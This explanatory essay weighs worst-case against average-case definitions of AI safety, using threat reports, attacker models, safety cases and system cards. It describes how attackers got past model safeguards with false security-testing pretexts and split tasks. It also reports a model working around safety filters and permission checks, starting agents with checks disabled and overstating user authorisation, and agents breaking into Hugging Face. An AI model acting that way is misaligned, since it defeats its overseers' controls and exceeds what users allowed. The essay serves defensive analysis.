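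In February 2024, OpenAI began reporting on the malicious groups it bans, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), these groups mostly added AI to work they were already doing. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code or text and probably assembled them elsewhere. One Russian-speaking malware developer used a few accounts and kept improving the same code over many conversations. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the hackers new offensive abilities.

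A test of only openly harmful requests would count those refusals in the model's favour and would not measure the help that followed. But a model that refused every harmless-looking piece would be useless to ordinary programmers, so OpenAI examines patterns in a user's behaviour as well as single requests.

Google saw attackers become more ambitious during 2025. Joyce, the head of its threat intelligence group, wrote that until January attackers had used Google's Gemini models mostly to save time, but some had since begun trying out malware that uses AI while it runs. Google's example is PROMPTFLUX, which prompts Gemini to rewrite its code in a disguised form. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers.

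The best-documented case of a powerful attacker is an espionage campaign from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

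The group had a state's resources but used a simple attack on Claude's safeguards. Its operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences and split the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. Most of their hacking tools were free and public. The pretext worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Claude also made their work harder by exaggerating its findings, such as by reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

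*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had sought help with developing malware. Only 6.5% had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, but these users tended to be the most dangerous.

Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score based on the threat they posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Because the score measures how worrying a case is, it can't be used to tell how many attacks succeeded.

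Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a lone activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each sustained attacks on multiple victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

Real attackers use adaptive attacks, at least against ordinary security software. In the September report, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The same approach could in principle work against a language model's safeguards, although the group was not using it for that.

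### Why threat reports are a poor census

A company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Suppose that 1,000 crude attackers and 100 skilled ones use a model, and the company catches 90% of the crude ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. Its records will contain 900 crude attackers and 10 skilled ones, so skilled attackers will appear to be about 1% of the total when they are really about 9%. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers will not appear in the records.

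Selective publication can skew the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify the users' techniques, which may have favoured more active users.

Even a record with no misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period to August 2026. The models' stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable had been public only since June, and skilled attackers may have gone undetected. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of attackers exist, but they do not show how common each kind is or how many attempts they make.

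### Adding up the attackers

If testers did know how many attackers of each kind there were, they could estimate the number who would succeed:

$$M=\sum_i n_i\,s_i$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of attackers of type *i*, *sᵢ* is the chance that each of them gets the help they want, and *M* is the expected number of successful attackers. If an attacker of type *i* makes *Kᵢ* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of working, then *sᵢ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ with *K* = *Kᵢ*. This is the formula behind ASR@K.

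Suppose 10,000 people attack a model. Of these, 9,900 are casual and give up after three attempts, 99 are persistent and make 300 each, and one is an expert who always succeeds. The table compares a model on which 1% of the other attackers' attempts work with one on which 0.1% do.

| Type of attacker | Number | Attempts each | Successes, 1% model | Successes, 0.1% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 9,900 | 3 | 294 | 30 |
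| Persistent | 99 | 300 | 94 | 26 |
| Expert | 1 | as many as needed | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 389 | 56 |

The expert has a 100% attack success rate against both models, but one model allows seven times as many successful attackers as the other. The stronger safeguards stop about 90% of the casual attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, but a smaller share of the persistent ones, who have more chances to succeed.

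If the expert shares a jailbreak and half of the other attackers reuse it, about 5,000 of them succeed whichever model they use. The totals become about 5,195 and 5,028, and the advantage of the stronger safeguards almost disappears.

The formula counts every success equally, which is reasonable only if the attackers would do similar amounts of damage. Testers could instead multiply each term by *dᵢ*, the expected damage from one success. If the expert would do 1,000 times as much damage as anyone else, the totals without sharing would equal 1,388 and 1,055 ordinary successes. The safer model would still be better, but its relative advantage would be much smaller than in a count of successful attackers.

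Getting help from a model is also only one step towards doing harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes social media posts that propagandists wrote with ChatGPT. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports a later case, in which a fake research centre run by Russian operatives mostly published original work by local employees, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

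### Why plan for ordinary attackers?

A test against the strongest attacker gives both models in the table a score of 100%. A developer who moved from the first to the second would prevent 333 successful attacks, but the score would not change. Real models would also all get the same score, since Davies's team has broken every one it has tested.

Focusing on the strongest attacker can also misdirect effort. In the example without sharing, stopping the expert would prevent one success. Halving the 1% success rate per attempt would prevent about 163 successes, most of them by casual attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their aim and that defenders should start with the likeliest threats. They see value even in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because they are more common.

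Facebook's spam detector, for example, had four layers when it was studied. The first layers block attacks at scale, and the system uses deep learning mainly in the last one, which few events reach. An expert with full access to that last model might defeat it every time, but a real spammer would have to get through all four layers without prompt feedback on what had worked.

Defenders of worst-case testing can answer that even when two models can both be broken, testers can still compare how much effort each one takes to break. They can also object that the most likely attack may not be the most harmful. If one attacker in 10,000 could cause a disaster, a developer could prevent nearly all the other successful attacks and still leave most of the danger in place.

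Attackers' behaviour also depends on the defences they face. If they choose the easiest method that works, the popularity of simple attacks shows only that simple attacks still work. Once a developer blocks those, some attackers will give up and others will try the next easiest method. Estimates of *nᵢ* and *Kᵢ* from last year's attackers could therefore be wrong as soon as the safeguards improve, so developers need to test somewhat stronger attacks than the ones they currently see.

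### When one expert is enough

The best argument for testing against experts is that they share what they find. In the example, stopping the expert prevents one success if the expert works alone, but about 4,800 if half of the others would have reused the jailbreak. The value of such a test depends heavily on how far jailbreaks spread.

Jailbreaks clearly spread. FAR.AI collected most of the techniques for its *AI Security Leaderboard* from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. AI Frontiers reports that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram is said to train its members in jailbreaking. Google describes an "underground jailbreak ecosystem", with illicit marketplaces that offer malicious AI services.

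Developers can limit the damage by fixing jailbreaks quickly. Suppose the people who would reuse the expert's jailbreak arrive evenly over a year, but the developer blocks it after a month. About 417 of them succeed with it, and everyone else has to rely on their own attempts. In total, about 790 people succeed against the 1% model and 471 against the 0.1% model. Resistance to ordinary attackers therefore matters more when a developer fixes jailbreaks quickly than when it leaves them open.

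However, a fix may not last. Companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely, so *AI Security Leaderboard* adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, and found that the underlying methods still worked. Someone with modest skills could make similar changes.

Fixes may also fail to reach other companies. AI Frontiers reports that bug-bounty participants at OpenAI and Anthropic generally must sign confidentiality agreements. These leave it unclear whether participants may report a jailbreak to every company whose models it affects. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks related to hacking allows them to do so. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information, but how much they use the arrangement is not public.

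Attackers can also switch to a different model. OpenAI found groups using several companies' models, and Anthropic later disrupted an influence operation that OpenAI had already banned. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of an effort that involved hundreds of staff and locally run AI models.

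If all 10,000 attackers in the example could use the 1% model from the start, improving another model from 1% to 0.1% would not reduce the total below 389. A low score for one company's model is then good evidence about that company's contribution to misuse, but weak evidence about how much misuse there will be overall.

This argument supports a common minimum standard for all companies more than testing each model against the strongest attacker, because even a perfectly secure model would not stop people from using a less secure one. Switching helps attackers only if the less secure model can do the job. A scammer who needs translations has many options, while someone who needs help that only the most capable models can give may have only two or three.

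The last argument for assuming strong attackers is that AI is making skill and persistence easier to come by. Suppose that half of the casual attackers in the example get a tool that makes 300 attempts for them. The number of successes rises to about 4,949 for the 1% model and 1,325 for the 0.1% model. Both increases are large, but the 0.1% model keeps much more of its advantage than when attackers share a jailbreak that always works. The success rate per attempt is almost irrelevant once such a jailbreak is shared, but it becomes more important when attackers can automate their attempts.

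Threat reports only partly support this argument. They show unskilled people getting a lot of hacking done with AI's help, which raises the harm from each success. They do not directly show that these people use AI to break safeguards, although research on automated attackers suggests they could. Companies can also detect a tool that makes hundreds of attempts more easily than a person who makes three.

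### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

A developer can estimate real misuse by combining a strong red team with a model of the likely attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

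The attackers in this safety case are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The company has experts write harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to ask. It then pays a red team to get answers and records how many requests each member fulfils over time. Partial answers get partial credit, and a response as helpful as the unprotected model's gets full credit.

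Constantly banning the red team would slow the test, so the company instead tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their record. The amount added depends on how long a second team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

The next step is to work out how many novices would put up with the extra effort. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage if one succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time *t* that people are willing to spend. The probability of success after time *t* is *p*₀(*t*) without the assistant and *p*ₛ(*t*) with the protected assistant. The extra harm the assistant causes per year is then

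$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\big[p_s(t)-p_0(t)\big]f(t)\,dt$$

The red team's results determine *p*ₛ. Suppose a novice would make *Q* requests per day to an unprotected assistant, and that getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. If *p*ᵤ is the probability of success with the unprotected assistant, then

$$p_s\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_u\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The safeguards make the same progress take longer, but they don't make success impossible. Suppose a project needs 90 requests at three per day, so it takes 30 days without safeguards. If the red team needs 45 days to get all 90 requests answered, adding those to the original 30 gives a novice's total of 75 days. If novices make 100 attempts per year, 20% would last 30 days but only 4% would last 75, and a tenth of those who finish succeed, then the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from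 2 per year to 0.4. If 0.1 would have happened without any AI, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.3 per year.

Clymer and colleagues assume realistic attackers but use a stronger red team to measure the obstacles those attackers would face. The testers should be more competent on average than novices, have at least the same resources, and be paid large sums if they succeed. If they are also faster than novices, the calculation will overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

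The main formula treats attempts as independent, so the authors examine a shared universal jailbreak in a separate simulation. They assume that the safeguards stop working for everyone at once, and calculate how quickly the risk rises. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the company's limit, because a novice still needs time to carry out the project. The company promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month, so it would have time to respond. To find such weaknesses early, it keeps its red team working after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

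That delay is much shorter for some kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone do great damage in a few days. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a breach of a software company in which criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A safety case for hacking would therefore have to rely much more on preventing the first successful jailbreak.

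Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people attempt a given kind of attack each year, and the companies' threat reports help only a little, for the reasons above. In the worked example, a tenfold error in *a* would change the estimated harm tenfold, however carefully the red team worked. The safety case also covers only novices, so a company worried about state-sponsored groups would need another argument for them.

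A company does not need to estimate attackers' behaviour if it can show that its model is not capable enough to help any attacker do serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an "inability" safety case and distinguishes it from one that relies on safeguards. As models become more capable, fewer companies will be able to make an inability case.

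### What the UK institute asks developers to do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. It recommends that developers first state in writing what their safeguards must prevent, preferably with the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making. For example, the requirement "Users must not be able to carry out malicious cyberattacks" becomes much easier to test once the developer adds whether the users are amateurs or professional criminals.

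Developers should then describe the safeguards they plan to use, including those that keep dangerous people from getting access and those that keep the other defences up to date. They should also collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The institute accepts red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks, and wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered. Developers should plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can invalidate old results. Finally, they should explain why all this is enough to meet the requirement they set.

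These steps do not settle how good a result has to be. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute says that developers also need thresholds that tie a measured level of protection to a decision about release. It presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, as one way to set these thresholds. A developer could still make its model look safe by assuming that few people will attack it or that attackers will give up quickly, so outside reviewers need to check these assumptions as well as the red team's results.

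## Which of the two should the word "safety" mean?

Suppose a company finds that its model does harm on three of every 100,000 ordinary requests, and that a skilled attacker can get weapons advice from it in an afternoon. Whether the company may call the model safe, and what work it has to do before release, depend on the definition. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Developers can learn from small, frequent harms and fix the cause, but nobody wants to wait for the first example of the worst harms before acting.

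### When one failure cannot be undone

Good average behaviour is enough when no small number of decisions matters much. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation "low stakes" if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts making a new kind of mistake, the developers notice, add examples to the training data and correct it. If the system makes *T* decisions before the correction takes effect and each mistake costs at most *c*, the total loss from that kind of mistake is at most *T* × *c*. With 10,000 decisions and at most $50 per mistake, the loss is at most $500,000. Retraining would come too late if a single mistake could start an epidemic.

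Christiano assumes low stakes so that he can study how to choose a good training objective while setting aside the problem of making a model pursue it reliably. He does not argue that real systems are low-stakes. The condition is demanding, since it requires, for example, that AI systems be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training before anyone can respond.

When the stakes are high, even a very low failure rate may be too high for a widely used model. If each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a billion independent requests is 63%.

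Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, therefore use two standards. The model should do its ordinary task well on average, and it should avoid a defined set of catastrophic failures altogether. They tested the idea with a language model that continued short stories, treating any continuation in which someone got hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophic failure. A classifier screened the continuations. Contractors, some using a software tool that helped them search, looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples.

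Even before this adversarial training, the classifier cut the share of continuations with injuries on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was close to the limit of what the team could measure. Yet a contractor needed only 13 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool, and 20 without it. After the training, these times rose to 26 and 44 minutes, while performance on ordinary stories stayed the same. Average performance therefore showed no difference between the two classifiers, although the second took about twice as long to fool.

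The experiment is also a problem for defining "safe" to mean that no attack works. Ziegler and colleagues chose a simple task, and people could still beat the improved classifier in less than an hour. They accept that preventing every catastrophic failure may be impossible with current methods, and propose measuring instead how often a system fails on examples adversaries have written and how hard it is to find a new failure.

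Shlegeris, who also worked on the story experiment, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people assume the worst for several distinct reasons and often confuse them. One reason is that something is working against you, such as a human attacker or a model that looks for gaps in its overseers' checks. Another is that you want a solution general enough not to depend on assumptions that might fail. A reader adds in a comment that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic cases.

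Only the first of those reasons is evidence of danger. A wish for generality or simpler theory may be a good reason to study the worst case, but it doesn't make the worst case more likely. The best reply to a worst-case definition of safety is that applying it everywhere means treating every flaw as though someone were looking for it. Every current model would also count as unsafe under that definition, because Davies's team at the UK institute has broken every system it has tested.

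### The case for counting ordinary harm

Most people who encounter an AI system are using it or affected by its decisions, not attacking it. If a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 conversations, ten million conversations will put about 1,000 people at risk. A jailbreak that makes the same chatbot write insults might embarrass the company but hurt almost nobody. A definition of safety that counted only the jailbreak would miss most of the harm.

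Training is also best at improving average-case safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued this in a 2023 essay, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. Like Qi and colleagues, they think such training is worthwhile even if determined people can get around it.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that many of the attacks studied in worst-case research match no real threat. Most papers on image classifiers at the time allowed the attacker only changes too small for a person to see. Researchers often justified this work by saying that someone might tamper with a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but that person could cover the sign or knock it over and would have no need for invisible changes. Making a classifier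 much more robust to tiny changes might therefore not make anyone on the road safer.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore say that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example, even in rough outline, of a real system and a motivated attacker.

This objection is to unrealistic threat models, so a realistic one answers it. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to consider hypothetical future threats too, though with a preference for real situations. Language models now offer convincing examples. In 2025, a state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage got past its safeguards with a false pretext, which is close to what testers do when they look for jailbreaks. The objection still applies to some tests, such as one that gives the attacker the weights of a model kept on its developer's own computers, unless the tester has reason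 to worry about theft.

A defender of averages can also account for disasters by weighting each harm by its damage, just as testers can weight attackers' successes. If the chatbot's dangerous advice causes 1,000 injuries a year, and each counts as 1 unit of damage, the advice adds 1,000 units to the expected yearly damage. A jailbreak with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a disaster a million times as bad as one injury also adds 1,000.

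The two definitions still need estimates from different sources, even if this approach seems to merge them. A company can estimate the injuries from its records, but it has no record of a disaster that has never happened. Its estimate for severe misuse therefore needs a worst-case test, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

### Two words for two problems

Some researchers would end the argument by giving each meaning its own word. Qi and colleagues, and Lin, Sun and Shroff in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for protection against opponents. There is a good practical case for this, because the two problems need different tests and a company can present progress on one as progress on the other if both have the same name.

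Incidents, however, are harder than tests to classify as safety or security problems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was an accident for OpenAI, since nobody there had intended it, but for Hugging Face it was an intrusion by hundreds of determined attackers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a security breach can cause a safety failure and that a safety failure can enable a breach.

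The defences overlap as well. OpenAI reports that it strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections against harmful hacking, whether the cause is a malicious user or the model's own misalignment. A company that assigned each cause to a separate team might build the same monitor twice, or never build it because each team expected the other to.

The distinction seems more useful for describing tests than events. Testers know whether they sampled ordinary requests or searched for harmful ones, but after an event people may not be able to agree on what a user or an agent intended.

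Using separate words for worst-case robustness and average-case behaviour would not make either kind of claim absolute, so writers would still have to say how much protection there is. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) says that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using models for harmful tasks, and no way to stop models from causing incidental harm during harmless ones.

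### Does a model have a safety level of its own?

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) rejects an assumption behind both definitions, that safety is a property of the model. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or file, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

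On this view, asking how often a model produces harmful text is a mistake whether or not there is an attacker, because whether text is harmful depends on the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email services' existing filters. They would still have red teams attack models, but mainly for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

The argument works best where the model's contribution is ordinary and a good defence exists at a later stage. It is weaker where the model's answer is hard to get elsewhere. No filter catches a new pathogen the way an email service catches spam, so withholding the instructions may be one of the few defences available. Developers can also answer part of the objection by stating the setting their claim applies to. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but a claim about misuse can be true of one and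 false of the other. Such a claim is still valid if it names the product, its users and its safeguards.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because other people will choose the settings.

### What the frameworks require

For severe misuse, companies and regulators have adopted worst-case standards that assume limits on the attacker. These standards concern catastrophes, where the argument from irreversible harm applies. They generally don't cover a rude reply or a single wrong dose.

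The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a standard, called ASL-3, for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get more of this help than other tools already offered. Because the standard was about consistent help, one bad answer would not break it.

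Anthropic has since changed its risk categories. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it placed the model in CB-1, the category for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was still below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

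The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. Before release, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework's safeguards against malicious users include resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring and limits on who gets access. It lists safeguards against a misaligned model separately.

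Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the higher threshold for hacking in September. Before the public had access, OpenAI began isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies and monitoring everything the model did internally, including its written reasoning.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Companies must also take into account how they release the model, which makes the requirement harder to meet for open weights.

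The Code treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of safety. It uses "security" mainly for protecting the model itself from theft and unauthorised access. A reader who uses the two words as Lin and colleagues do would therefore look for jailbreaks in the wrong part of the Code.

| Document | What triggers the standard | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get such help consistently |
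| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | "High" or "Critical" capability | Risk of severe harm is sufficiently minimised |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk from the most capable models | Mitigations are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure |

None of these standards sets a maximum attack success rate. That is defensible, since a rate means little without the attacker's budget and goals, but it gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what "sufficiently" means.

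### How the system cards report the two kinds of result

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz goes through chapter by chapter, keeps different kinds of evidence apart. Tests for catastrophic risks come first, followed by hacking, harmful requests, the behaviour of agents (including prompt injection) and alignment. The alignment chapter covers how the model behaved in pilot use.

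The card for the previous pair also reports the two separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it was the most robust Claude model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection. A combined score could have hidden both changes.

Anthropic also monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks turned off. It was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. Despite this low rate, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. In assessing this risk, it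 gave a few known failures more weight than good average behaviour.

OpenAI mixes the two kinds of evidence more in its public summary of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model answered challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Some of these requests came from real use and others from human red-teamers. Astra handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. The summary groups the two sources together, so it does not show whether the improvement was larger for ordinary users or for attackers. The full card treats jailbreaks separately and reports that Astra resists them significantly better than its predecessor did, including over longer interactions.

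In its tests of biological ability, OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that a model cannot appear incapable just by declining to answer. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that this adjustment produced the few large jumps in Astra's results. More refusals could therefore make a model look more dangerous on a capability test and safer on a test of harmful requests, even within the same system card.

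### What decides a release

A release decision usually starts with how capable the model is, which neither definition measures. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the jump in its abilities. When a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the safeguards against misuse determine who gets access to what.

Anthropic says it can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most products, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The safeguards hinder some kinds of legitimate work more than others. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, but a security researcher whose requests repeatedly trigger the filter would be hindered much more.

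OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. The public version can review code and fix flaws, but refuses to write working exploits for them. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more people through a programme for defenders.

Worse results in ordinary use have not had the same effect. In its June card, Anthropic described Fable 5's hacking safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. It also reported that the model had got worse at conversations about suicide and self-harm, but released it anyway. It released Fable 5.1 despite the weaker results on single harmful requests, though the safety instructions in its chat product improved those results. These decisions may have been reasonable, since a developer can weigh a modest decline against other gains, but they show that the two kinds of result carry different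 weight.

OpenAI's alignment evaluation is a partial exception. Astra had to pass it before OpenAI's staff could use the model, so bad behaviour that no attacker had prompted could in principle have stopped the process early. After Hugging Face, a company has a clear reason to want such a check before internal use as well as before release.

A worst-case failure can also make a released model unavailable. The export controls over a jailbreak did this to Fable 5, even though its record with ordinary users had not changed. Poireault reported its return around 1 July.

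Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind these decisions. Anthropic says external testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, but the company makes the final judgement. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on how transparent they were and how far readers could verify them. The researchers did not test the models.

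Mowshowitz thinks most of Anthropic's decisions are good but calls its assessments of borderline risks "a function of vibes". In one biology test of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participating teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what result would have put it over.
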